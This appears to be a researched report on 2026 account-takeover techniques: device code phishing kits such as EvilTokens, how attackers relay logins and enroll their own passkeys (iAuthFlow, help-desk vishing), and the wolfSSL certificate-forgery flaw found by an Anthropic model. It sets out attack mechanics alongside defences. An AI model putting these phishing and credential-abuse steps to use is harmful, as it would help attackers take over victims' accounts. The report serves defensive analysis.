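| 344 organisations | Huntress | Affected organisations in five countries | 16 days from 2 March 2026 |
| 1,380% increase | Huntress | Device code phishing attacks in its incident data | January–April 2026, compared with July–December 2025 |
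| 37.5 times | Push Security | Phishing pages its researchers detected | Growth during 2026, up from 15 times at the start of March |
| More than 12,000 inboxes | Microsoft | Accounts broken into through EvilTokens, at over 10,000 organisations | February–September 2026 |

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* draws on incidents at organisations the company protects. An increase of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many attacks. The earlier period lasted six months and the later one four, so if Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose even more:

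14.8 × 6 / 4 ≈ 22 times

But Paubox, an email security company, reports that more than half of the incidents belonged to two large waves. Without them, the total would have risen at most 7.4 times, which is still a large increase but depends much less on one or two very active groups. The technique was also uncommon among ordinary criminals in 2025, so the count started low and a small rise in incidents could produce a large multiple.

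Push Security's figure is harder to interpret as a number of attacks because it counts pages, and one page can catch hundreds of people or nobody. Attackers who put the code directly in an email didn't need a page to display it, so the switch to fresh codes would have created more pages even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Push also thinks the new pages are easier to discover. The login company Okta later cited Push's earlier figure, a 15-fold increase, as growth in attacks.

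Microsoft's total is the most useful for judging harm because it counts accounts that attackers entered. It also covers only one service. Huntress told CyberScoop that it had prevented further activity in all the accounts it saw, so the 344 organisations it counted had lost control of a login but not necessarily any money.

### AI or the rental market

Device code phishing is older than these services, and attackers could do serious damage with it before EvilTokens appeared. Push Security traces the first description to 2020, the first tool to 2021 and the first known real attacks to August 2024. By February 2025 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2372, which Push links to Russia, was running a device code phishing campaign. Criminals later combined device codes with phone calls to reach companies' Salesforce accounts, in a campaign that eventually compromised more than 1,000 organisations.

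Rented kits had also long helped unskilled criminals. Tycoon 2FA, which appeared in August 2023, relayed logins through fake pages. Its messages reached more than 500,000 organisations a month, and by mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, CyberScoop reported. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit said Tycoon 2FA let criminals with limited expertise run sophisticated campaigns (Technology Record, *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*). Microsoft (2025) likewise said that criminals don't need to be sophisticated to do widespread harm when it seized 338 websites belonging to another service, RaccoonO365.

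Some of the growth may come from attackers switching kits. Microsoft (2026) says attackers often switch to alternatives when it disrupts a popular tool, and Okta has seen signs of some attackers moving from relay kits to device codes. Microsoft announced its action against Tycoon 2FA on 4 March, which may have led customers to switch. The action can't explain the whole rise, because Push had already counted a fifteenfold increase by the start of March.

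The best evidence on AI's contribution to the messages comes from an experiment. TechRadar's *The fake Rolex problem* reports that 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated, AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. The AI emails cost about four cents each. Their click rate was 350% higher than that of generic phishing, which implies a rate of about 12% for the generic emails:

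54% / 4.5 = 12%

The AI's messages worked much better than a generic one but no better than an expert's. That is a large gain for someone who can't write a convincing email or afford to hire someone who can. A skilled fraudster mainly saves time. But the experiment measured clicks, and a victim of device code phishing also has to enter a code and approve a request.

The effects of AI and automation are easy to confuse, as a calculation shows. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages and people click at the rates found in the experiment. Suppose also that 10% of those who click do so before an emailed code expires, and that 20% of people with a valid code approve the request. These two percentages are invented.

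old method: 10,000 × 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 24 accounts

with fresh codes: 10,000 × 0.12 × 1.00 × 0.20 = 240 accounts

with fresh codes and AI messages: 10,000 × 0.54 × 1.00 × 0.20 = 1,080 accounts

The total rises 45-fold, with fresh codes accounting for a factor of ten and the messages for a factor of 4.5. If the attacker had already been sending expert messages, AI would add nothing to the success rate. Someone who sees only 24 accounts in one period and 1,080 in the next can't tell which case applies. Microsoft attributed the April campaign's higher success rate to automation and fresh codes, which suggests that the AI-written messages were not the main cause.

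Most of the companies don't separate AI's effect from that of other factors. In Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), Kyle Hanslovan, the chief executive of Huntress, says the combination of AI-written content, automation and subscriptions is lowering the barrier to phishing. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that removing the AI features would raise the barrier again. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit put more weight on AI, calling EvilTokens "The AI Chatbot Built for Cybercrime" in the title of Microsoft's September statement.

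### Evidence that could separate them

Pieterse (2026), in *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service*, examined two phishing kits that use device codes. One, which he named TokenLover, has an AI system that reads stolen mailboxes and maps a company's payments. The other, YaksaLover, has no AI features and finds useful emails by keyword. Yet YaksaLover covers more of the attack, from designing the fake page to forwarding stolen mail, so a beginner could apparently run a whole campaign without AI. To measure what AI adds, investigators would need to know how many messages each kit's customers sent, how many accounts they took over and how much money they stole.

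Even then, more capable criminals might prefer the kit with AI, and their skill would look like an effect of the software. Records from a single service would remove some of this bias. Huntress found an announcement in which EvilTokens' sellers said they had added AI tools, so anyone with the service's records could compare the same customers before and after the change. The comparison would be much stronger if some customers had received the tools later than others, because a seasonal rise in phishing or another update would then affect both groups.

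A controlled trial could test the messages separately. Researchers would send employees at consenting companies either one of a kit's ready-made messages or an AI-written one, keep everything else the same, and count how many in each group approve a harmless test request. The ready-made message is the right comparison because the kit's customers would still have it without AI.

To tell whether AI brought in new criminals, investigators would still need to find out what EvilTokens customers had done before they subscribed. If most had come from Tycoon 2FA, the service may have changed their method without adding many attackers. If many were new, investigators would then need to check whether they had used the AI features at all.

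AI may also have affected the rental market. Push Security has identified at least 14 device code kits, and sees signs of AI in the explanatory comments in early EvilTokens code. Pieterse found similar comments in both kits he examined, including the one without AI features. Such comments are weak evidence that AI wrote the code, but AI plausibly lets more people build kits and build them faster. More competition could make kits cheaper or better, even for a beginner who never uses a model. Comparing kits with and without AI features would miss this effect. Detecting it would require records over time of how many kits were on sale, what they cost and how long they took to build.

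Current evidence suggests that unskilled customers could capture logins mainly because of the kits and their automation. AI probably made the phishing messages more persuasive than those a beginner would write alone, and made stolen mailboxes quicker to exploit.

### Turning the method off

A company's direct defence is to block device code login for everyone who doesn't need it. Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible, and Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, gave similar advice in *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026).

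Blocking works even if the user notices nothing wrong. If she believes the email, enters the code and completes the second factor, Microsoft will still refuse to issue a token by this route. The last step in the calculation above falls to zero, so sending better messages, or more of them, makes no difference.

Training and email filters can only reduce the number of people who reach that step. Huntress reported that the EvilTokens messages passed through the filters of several large security companies. In March, it responded by blocking logins from the attackers' hosting provider at more than 60,000 organisations. The block stopped logins from the campaign's current servers, but attackers can rent others elsewhere, and Push has found near-copies of EvilTokens on other providers.

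Most office workers never use device code login, but many software developers do, because some of their tools rely on it. Push says Microsoft now recommends that organisations block the method if they haven't used it in the past 25 days. Others can first record who uses it, then block it with narrow exceptions. Some services offer no way to turn it off. Google limits the damage by not letting device code logins reach Gmail, Calendar and most other Workspace data.

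A block doesn't remove an attacker who already has a token. Changing the password may not be enough, and some kits also add their own login key to the account. Microsoft warns that an existing token may keep working for up to an hour even after an administrator ends the user's sessions, so it recommends temporarily disabling the account.

Attackers can also look for other ways to get the same tokens. Push describes a related technique, ConsentFix, that abuses a different login process, so blocking device codes doesn't stop it.

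## Passkeys, and how attackers go around them

Passkeys stop phishing kits that relay a login through a fake site, but they don't stop device code phishing. So attackers have started to avoid the passkey. They steer people to a weaker login method, talk someone into a reset, steal the session after login, or add their own passkey to the account.

### How a passkey login works

Passkeys use two standards, together called FIDO2. WebAuthn covers the exchange between a website and a browser, and CTAP covers the exchange between the browser and a separate device, such as a phone or a USB security key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first version of WebAuthn in March 2019 and the current one, Level 3, on 25 August 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Level 3 formalised passkey behaviour that browsers had offered since 2024.

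As W3C's *Proposed Advancement of Web Authentication* (2026) explains, each key pair belongs to one site, and the user's device creates it when the site asks. Suppose that a customer of a bank at bank.example sets up a passkey on her phone and later uses it:

1. The bank's site asks for a new passkey. Her phone checks her fingerprint, face or PIN and creates a key pair for bank.example. It keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the bank stores with her account.
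2. When she next logs in, the bank sends a fresh challenge.
3. Her browser makes a record of the challenge and the address of the site that sent it. The site can't alter the address in this record.
4. Her phone finds the private key for bank.example, checks her fingerprint or PIN again, and computes a signature that covers the browser's record.
5. The bank checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own, and that the signature matches the stored public key.

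The phone uses the fingerprint or PIN only to unlock the key, and never sends either to the bank. NIST counts this as two factors in a single step, because the user needs both the phone and the fingerprint or PIN. NIST allows at most ten wrong PINs in a row, so a thief who stole the phone would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, though people often choose predictable ones.

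### Why a look-alike site can't relay it

Suppose an attacker puts a copy of the bank's site at bank-login.example and persuades the customer to log in there. If she uses a password and an app code, the fake site can pass both to the real bank, which lets the attacker in.

If she uses a passkey, the attacker can still start a login at the real bank, receive a challenge and forward it to her browser. But the browser lets a site request only passkeys that belong to its own address, and she has none for bank-login.example, so her phone can't sign the challenge.

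Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the signed record would contain the address bank-login.example, so the bank would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address, because any change makes the signature invalid and only the customer's phone can produce a new one. The customer could create a new passkey on the fake site, but the bank wouldn't recognise it.

This protection doesn't depend on her noticing the fake site, as NIST requires of any phishing-resistant login. AI-written messages may bring more people to the fake site, but the bank still rejects every relayed passkey login because the signature is for the wrong address. Faster software helps an attacker use a six-digit code before it expires, but it doesn't make that signature valid.

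Passkeys also work when the user logs in on someone else's computer. The computer displays a QR code, she scans it with her phone, and the two devices must make contact over a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth. An attacker who sends her a QR code from another city fails because her phone is too far from the attacker's computer. Device code login has no such check, so an attacker can email the victim a code from anywhere.

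WebAuthn relies on the site's name, so NIST considers it somewhat weaker than methods that tie the signature to one encrypted connection, as US government smart cards do. An attacker who obtained a certificate for the bank's real name and could redirect its traffic might defeat WebAuthn but not those methods. WebAuthn Level 3 lets a company use one passkey across several related domains, but the company chooses the domains, so an attacker can't add a look-alike.

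### A kit that adds the attacker's own passkey

*iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026), from the email security company Abnormal, describes a phishing kit that appeared on a Russian-language crime forum. The kit costs $10,000, compared with $1,500 to join EvilTokens, and the seller charges extra for modules. The version Abnormal examined targets Google accounts, and the seller also advertises versions for Microsoft, iCloud and LinkedIn.

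In the seller's recorded demonstration, the victim logs in through a fake Google page, and a browser on the attacker's server passes everything she types to Google. The test account already has a passkey, and Google offers it as one way to log in, but the person playing the victim types a code from an authenticator app instead. The kit relays the code, which logs the attacker's browser in to her account.

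The fake page keeps the victim waiting with a message about verification while the kit opens her account settings and adds a passkey that the attacker controls. According to the kit's log, this took six seconds. The victim later changes her password, which ends the attacker's session. When Google asks for further proof, the attacker chooses "Try another way" and logs in with the added passkey.

An attacker with access to an account gains more by adding a passkey than by adding a phone number or authenticator app. Codes from a phone or app usually work only together with the password, so they become much less useful once the password is changed. With a passkey, the attacker can log in without the password, and changing the password doesn't remove the passkey.

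All the evidence for the kit comes from its seller, who wants to make it look effective. Abnormal studied forum posts, videos and a test copy, but did not run the attack and describes no real victims. It also notes that Google may demand further proof before adding a passkey, so the six-second result may not be typical. SecurityWeek's *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* also stresses how little anyone knows about the kit. But the central claim is plausible, because the attack only needs a service that accepts a weaker login and then lets that session add a passkey.

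Abnormal does not report any use of AI in iAuthFlow. This is slight evidence that the kit has no AI features, because the sellers of EvilTokens advertised theirs and iAuthFlow's seller would have the same reason to do so. AI may still have helped to write the software.

### Fake passkey setup by phone

On 9 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a series of break-ins into companies' cloud accounts that it had tracked since May. They often begin with a call or text to an employee's personal phone. The attacker claims to be from the company's IT help desk and says the employee must immediately update their passkey or another login setting.

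The passkey is usually a pretext. The caller directs the employee to a fake site that relays an ordinary login, or gets her to approve a device code. In another pattern, the attackers already had a working password and had apparently registered their own authenticator app on the account days earlier.

In one case Microsoft reconstructed, the attacker got past the second factor within a minute and opened the account's sign-in settings within four. Attackers typically added a phone number or authenticator app of their own, then searched the company's files and email. They collected data slowly, at fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, probably to blend in with normal work. Microsoft links the method to several groups, some of which pass their access to extortion gangs.

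Microsoft found signs of automation, including a program that downloaded files in bulk, but did not report that the attackers used AI. AI use could easily have gone unnoticed, because login records don't show who wrote a program or how a caller prepared. The calls also went to personal phones, so an employee's memory was sometimes the only evidence of how an attack began.

Okta has seen similar attacks. It says that until 2025, attackers used fake help-desk calls mostly to get users to enter passwords and codes on phishing sites. Some have since begun targeting the processes for adding a login method or resetting a password. In a recent month, one in five of Okta's warnings to customers concerned a web address containing the word "passkey".

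How often attackers succeed in adding passkeys this way is less certain. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* examines a kit that imitates passkey setup for Entra, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Okta thought the attackers probably used the kit to register their own passkeys, but had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts.

Another group needs hardly any software. Active since at least June 2026, it looks for organisations that let staff reset their own passwords. The attacker requests a reset, calls the employee at the same time and persuades them to approve it. Okta has not seen this group use a phishing kit. A model that writes code would add little to such an attack, although AI could help research employees or script the call. Okta does not report that the group used AI for either.

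### Closing the weaker routes

A passkey fully protects an account against relayed logins only if the service stops accepting weaker login methods. In the iAuthFlow demonstration, a passkey was available, but the account also accepted an app code. Google lets organisations restrict the second factor to security keys and passkeys, which would leave the kit with no code to relay.

NIST's current rules, which Temoshok and colleagues published in July 2025, require phishing-resistant logins only in some cases. At the lowest of their three login levels, a password alone is enough. At the middle level, which federal agencies must use if they make personal information available online, the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant method. Members of the public may choose a weaker one, but agencies must require phishing-resistant logins from their own staff, contractors and partners.

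At the highest level, every login must be phishing-resistant, and the private key must stay inside protected hardware. This rules out synced passkeys, which a cloud service copies to all of a user's devices. Synced passkeys resist fake sites just as well and are easier to replace if the user loses a phone, but a key that software can copy is easier to steal.

NIST also requires users to prove their identity before adding a login method, but that rule might not stop iAuthFlow. A user must log in at the middle level before adding a passkey for that level. A password and an app code are enough for that login, and the attacker has just relayed both.

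Microsoft and Okta recommend a stricter rule that would stop the attack by making users log in again with a phishing-resistant method before adding or changing any credential. Microsoft also advises allowing such changes only from company-managed devices or known locations. New employees have no passkey to confirm with, so in Okta's strongest setup they receive a security key that their employer has already registered.

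The service must also notify the user through a separate channel when someone adds a credential. If the only notice goes to a mailbox the attacker controls, the attacker can delete it. NIST requires services to support at least two contact addresses, which helps only if the user has provided a second one.

Abnormal advises organisations to respond to a successful attack by ending all sessions, removing unfamiliar passkeys and revoking the access of connected apps. They should also check for mail-forwarding rules and changed recovery details before returning the account to its owner.

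### Lost phones and help desks

If someone loses her only passkey, NIST lets her recover a middle-level account with one recovery code plus one remaining credential, such as a texted code and a password. An attacker who already has the password only needs to persuade the owner to read out the code, even if she normally logs in with a passkey.

The same recovery rule applies to most accounts at the highest login level, so their recovery process can be much easier to attack than their login. The exception is an account whose owner proved her identity in person under NIST's strictest procedure. To recover it, she must pass a biometric comparison with the record from that visit.

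Okta's solution is to make recovery rare. If every employee has phishing-resistant credentials on two devices, such as a laptop and a phone, anyone who loses one can use the other to replace it. The company can then remove the "forgot password" link and save slower checks for people who have lost access to both. For them, Okta suggests an identity document and a live face check, though forged video can threaten the face check too.

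Help-desk staff with the power to reset accounts can also bypass every technical control. Microsoft recommends a rigorous identity check before each reset and an alert afterwards. It also advises giving employees a verified way to report unexpected requests, since attackers may pose as the help desk instead of calling it.

In *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access for an employee who lost a passkey. Of those, 41% cited employees registering more than one credential or device as a reason. The question did not cover whether the organisations could keep an impostor out during recovery.

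### Sessions tied to a device

A passkey doesn't stop malware from stealing the session token after login, but session time limits reduce the damage. NIST recommends a new login at least every 24 hours at its middle authentication assurance level and requires one at least every 12 hours at the highest.

Device-bound sessions apply the idea behind passkeys to the token. At login, the browser creates a key pair and gives the service the public key. The service issues a short-lived token, and the browser must sign a new challenge to renew it. A thief who copies the token to another computer loses access when it expires, because the private key is still on the victim's machine. Malware on that machine can still use the session there.

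Binding a session to a device does not help against iAuthFlow, because Google logs in the attacker's browser directly and the session would be tied to the attacker's computer. The same is true of device code phishing. Microsoft's advice to require a managed device is more useful against these attacks, because the service would refuse the attacker's computer even with a valid login.

### How many people use passkeys

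The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its April 2026 survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and about half said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time.

Figures for actual logins are lower. Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, reported in October that passkeys account for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. In October 2025, the FIDO Alliance published data from several companies that had adopted passkeys early. About 36% of accounts had a passkey, but only 26% of logins used one. If people with and without passkeys log in equally often, the share of logins in which passkey owners used their passkey is:

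26% / 36% ≈ 72%

So they would have used another method more than a quarter of the time. This helps attackers, because a fake page that asks for a code looks normal to someone who still types codes regularly.

Companies are in a similar position. The FIDO Alliance also surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, and found that 68% of the organisations had introduced passkeys for staff or were introducing or testing them. Yet 57% still mainly used logins that a fake site can relay, including 11% that relied on a password alone, while 30% mainly used passkeys. Security professionals are not far ahead. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Yubico and Okta in which 43% of them still logged in to work with passwords.

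None of these figures measures a fall in account takeovers. The closest is the FIDO Alliance's finding that 32% of organisations that had begun introducing passkeys reported fewer phishing-related incidents, which doesn't show how large the reductions were. The answers came from people involved in choosing their organisation's login methods, and the survey had no comparison group. The early adopters also reported 81% fewer login-related help-desk incidents, but many of those probably involved forgotten passwords.

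How the signature works is therefore strong evidence that passkeys stop relayed logins, but only for that one attack. How many account takeovers passkeys prevent overall depends on how many attackers switch to another route. A service could measure this by removing weaker logins for randomly chosen groups of passkey users at different times and comparing takeovers between the groups. The UK government may be able to do this, since it is introducing passkeys for more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

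## Forged certificates in the wolfSSL library

Passkeys depend on the browser correctly identifying the site it has reached, which it does by checking the site's certificate. Someone who can forge certificates might defeat a login that is otherwise very hard to attack. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL, a library of code that programmers build into their own products, could accept forged certificates. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), billions of devices use wolfSSL.

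### How a device trusts a site it has never met

Sites usually get their certificates from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address before signing a statement that a public key belongs to it.

Suppose a thermostat connects to its maker's server at heating.example for the first time. An impostor could answer instead and send its own public key, so the thermostat needs a way to check that the key it receives belongs to heating.example. It can't store every site's key in advance, so its maker installs the public keys of a limited number of authorities, known as roots.

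Roots rarely sign the certificates of ordinary sites, because it would be a disaster if a root's private key were stolen, and frequent use makes theft more likely. Instead, they sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which then sign certificates for sites. The server therefore sends the thermostat both its own certificate and the intermediate's. The thermostat checks the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root's public key, which it already has. It then uses the public key in the intermediate's certificate to check the signature on the server's certificate.

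The thermostat also checks that the certificate is for heating.example, that it hasn't expired, and that the intermediate has permission to sign for others. Certificates are public, so an impostor could copy a genuine one. The server must therefore also sign some data from the current connection with its private key, which the impostor doesn't have.

Certificates can also identify the device or person connecting to a server. A company can require one from each device or employee instead of a password.

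Any root certificate authority that a device trusts can certify any web address, so an attacker who could forge the signature of one such authority could pose as any site.

### The comparison that wolfSSL left out

There are several methods of making digital signatures, and an authority's key is meant for one of them. Each certificate specifies the method its authority supposedly used. Anthropic's advisory *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that wolfSSL never checked whether this method matched the authority's key. If they didn't match, the library could accept a signature the authority had not made. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

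An attacker who forges a certificate also chooses which method it names, and so could create the mismatch at will. The attacker did not need the authority's private key, because the code did not require a valid signature. The underlying mathematics was sound, since nobody had found a way to make a valid signature without that key.

Like the two-factor zero-day, this was a logic flaw, which ordinary automatic tools rarely detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such flaws and reports that the simplest worked best.

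To exploit the flaw, an attacker still had to intercept a device's connection or steer the device to a fake server. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), which reproduces the official record, adds that the flaw affected checks of ECDSA, a common signature method, and only in copies of wolfSSL that also had either of two other methods turned on. The number of vulnerable devices was therefore probably well below the number that use wolfSSL.

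The flaw did not expose most people who visit their bank in a browser, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari check certificates with libraries other than wolfSSL. Anthropic's example of a fake bank website that looks perfectly legitimate therefore also needs qualifying. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194*, an AI-generated summary from a cloud security company, lists routers, cars, connected household devices, and industrial and military systems as the main places where wolfSSL is used.

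The official record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but its description mentions only "reduced security" of certificate-based authentication. An administrator who read only the description could easily have missed that the flaw allowed attackers to forge certificates for any site.

### Two weeks from report to patch

Anthropic reported the flaw to wolfSSL on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL replied the same day. According to Wiz, wolfSSL added the fix to its public code on 6 April. wolfSSL released the corrected version, 5.9.1, on 8 April. Anthropic published its technical account on 2 June, 55 days after the release.

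wolfSSL says Anthropic's findings led to eight CVEs and prompted the release of 5.9.1. According to the company, it already runs automatic tests on every change, uses fuzzers, static analysers and AI tools it built itself, and has outside experts review the code. It says it was also spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, and that none of them had found what Mythos Preview did.

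This is unusually good evidence of uplift, because it compares the model with tools that skilled defenders were already using on the same two million lines of code. The company reporting the flaws also had little reason to exaggerate them, since they were in its own product. But the comparison wasn't controlled. wolfSSL does not say how it instructed the other models, and neither company says how much computing power Anthropic used. Some of the difference could come from the instructions and software around the model.

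By November, Anthropic's public list contained 13 CVEs for wolfSSL. Six are memory errors, the type of flaw fuzzers are designed to find. Five are failures to verify a certificate, a signature or the integrity of data, and two are weak uses of encryption.

### Comparable flaws in Botan and OpenVM

A day after the wolfSSL report, Anthropic reported a similar flaw in Botan, another cryptography library. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* credits Claude with finding the flaw. An Anthropic researcher then confirmed it and told Botan's maintainer that a language model had found it. The maintainer released a patch ten days later, on 6 April.

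Debian's *CVE-2026-34580* traces the cause to a function whose name suggested that it checked whether Botan already had a given certificate. In fact, it only checked for one with the same identifying details. In version 3.11.0, the developers added code that assumed a match meant the certificates were identical, so Botan could treat a stranger's certificate as a trusted root. OpenSSL, a more widely used library, rejected the forged certificate that Anthropic used for its test, so the fault was in Botan's code and not in the way certificates work.

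The next version of Botan, 3.11.1, also fixed a flaw in client authentication. A server that required a certificate from each client could still process data from a client that had not provided one. The flaw's entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, does not list who found it.

Other researchers have found missing checks with publicly available models. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenVM, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. A library that comes with OpenVM did not properly check a value supplied by the computer making the proof, so that computer could forge part of the proof. Chaliasos and Pham's company found the flaw with an AI auditor running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and people then confirmed and reported it. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore did not stop others from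 finding some flaws of this kind.

Anthropic's list also includes flaws in ordinary logins. Claude found a way to bypass authentication completely in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, and gain administrator powers. Ten of the 95 CVEs on the list in early November belong to categories for bypassed authentication, faulty certificate checks or failure to verify where data came from. Most of the others are memory errors.

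### A head start that ends with the patch

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In April it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use similar models. It committed up to $100 million in credits for this use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

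Anthropic explained in May that it had restricted the model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like it. The arrangement seems to have worked as intended for wolfSSL. Wiz found no public attack code and no confirmed attacks when the flaw became known, which suggests that the fix was ready before attackers found it.

That advantage began to shrink as soon as the fix was public, because attackers could compare the old code with the new, as exploit_agent does automatically. Anthropic withheld its technical account for another eight weeks, which made the work harder for attackers, but they could still see the change in wolfSSL's code.

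Browsers mostly update themselves. Firefox 150 alone contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla found while testing Mythos Preview, and users did not need to know about any of them. A router is different. wolfSSL has to release the fix, the router's maker has to build it into new software and test it, and the owner usually has to install the result. Suppose that makers issue an update for 70% of affected devices, and that owners install it on half of those:

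0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

The other 65% stay vulnerable, no matter how quickly wolfSSL responded. These percentages are invented, but many manufacturers stop supporting a device long before its owner throws it away.

Devices that never receive the fix are mainly useful to attackers who can intercept connections, such as an intelligence agency or someone on the same network. The flaw is much less useful to criminals like the FortiGate attacker, who searched the internet for anything that accepted a common password. Defenders therefore probably gained more than attackers from the discovery of CVE-2026-5194, at least where someone installs updates.

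### Found much faster than fixed

wolfSSL is a company with paid staff. Much of the other software that Anthropic scans depends on volunteers, and they have fixed only a small share of what the models found. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an early version of the figures for reports and patches.

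| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog almost tripled. Maintainers fixed another 532 flaws in these 164 days, or just over three a day. At that rate, the existing backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic reported nothing more:

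4,458 / (532 / 164) ≈ 1,374 days

The true number of patched flaws may be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic may not notice. But a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through this review. Anthropic sent the rest directly, and they may contain false alarms. Thousands of confirmed flaws may also still be unreported.

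Critics have questioned the numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it can reveal the contents, so that outsiders can later confirm that the description hasn't changed, though a hash can't show that a flaw is serious. Outsiders can now do this check for Botan but not yet for wolfSSL, because the original text of the wolfSSL finding mentions other flaws that are still secret.

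About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with the company's detailed records. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the records showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably well below what Claude's ratings suggest, though wolfSSL also rated CVE-2026-5194 as critical.

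Garrity also cites the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. If 94% of findings were real in every project, the chance of three or more false alarms in five would be less than 1 in 500. Accuracy therefore probably varies between projects. Developers have examined curl very thoroughly, which leaves fewer real flaws to find.

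Accurate reports can overwhelm a maintainer too. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the main developer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports in one email after signing up for Anthropic's free scanner. He tested them all and found no false alarms. But he maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. At two hours per fix, the reports would take him more than four months of full-time work. He points out that Mozilla had over 100 developers for its 271 fixes.

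Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, about as long as wolfSSL took. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

### Proving that code is free of a flaw

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that instead of racing to patch each new flaw, developers should prove that their software doesn't contain such flaws. Galois sells this kind of work, called formal verification, but the backlog supports its argument.

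A test shows what a program does with one input, while a proof can cover every input of a stated kind, which may be far more than anyone could test. The author writes the proof in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. Experts used to spend years on such proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers them an ideal job for language models, because a model that writes nonsense does no harm when the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

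In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what a processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

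EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers had written for fuzzing these libraries. Given any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a design much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof for a complete x86 program on Linux, which he believes is the first of its kind.

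A proof that wolfSSL never crashes would not have ruled out CVE-2026-5194, because the library accepted forged certificates without crashing. To catch the flaw, someone would have had to state a rule for accepting certificates and try to prove that the code follows it. One such rule is that the library may accept a certificate only if every signature in its chain is valid for the key of the authority named as the signer. The proof would have failed because of the missing comparison.

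*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that choosing the rule is now the difficult part. A checked proof confirms only that a model of the software obeys the rules written for it, and a reasonable rule can still miss the problem. In Botan, a proof that the misnamed function looked for matching details would have succeeded, because the function did look for them. The error was in how the newer code relied on that function, so the rule would have to cover the whole process of accepting a certificate.

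Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also lists what a reader still has to trust, including the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. Experts used to examine these closely because verified programs were rare. AI now produces so many proofs that few will get the same attention.

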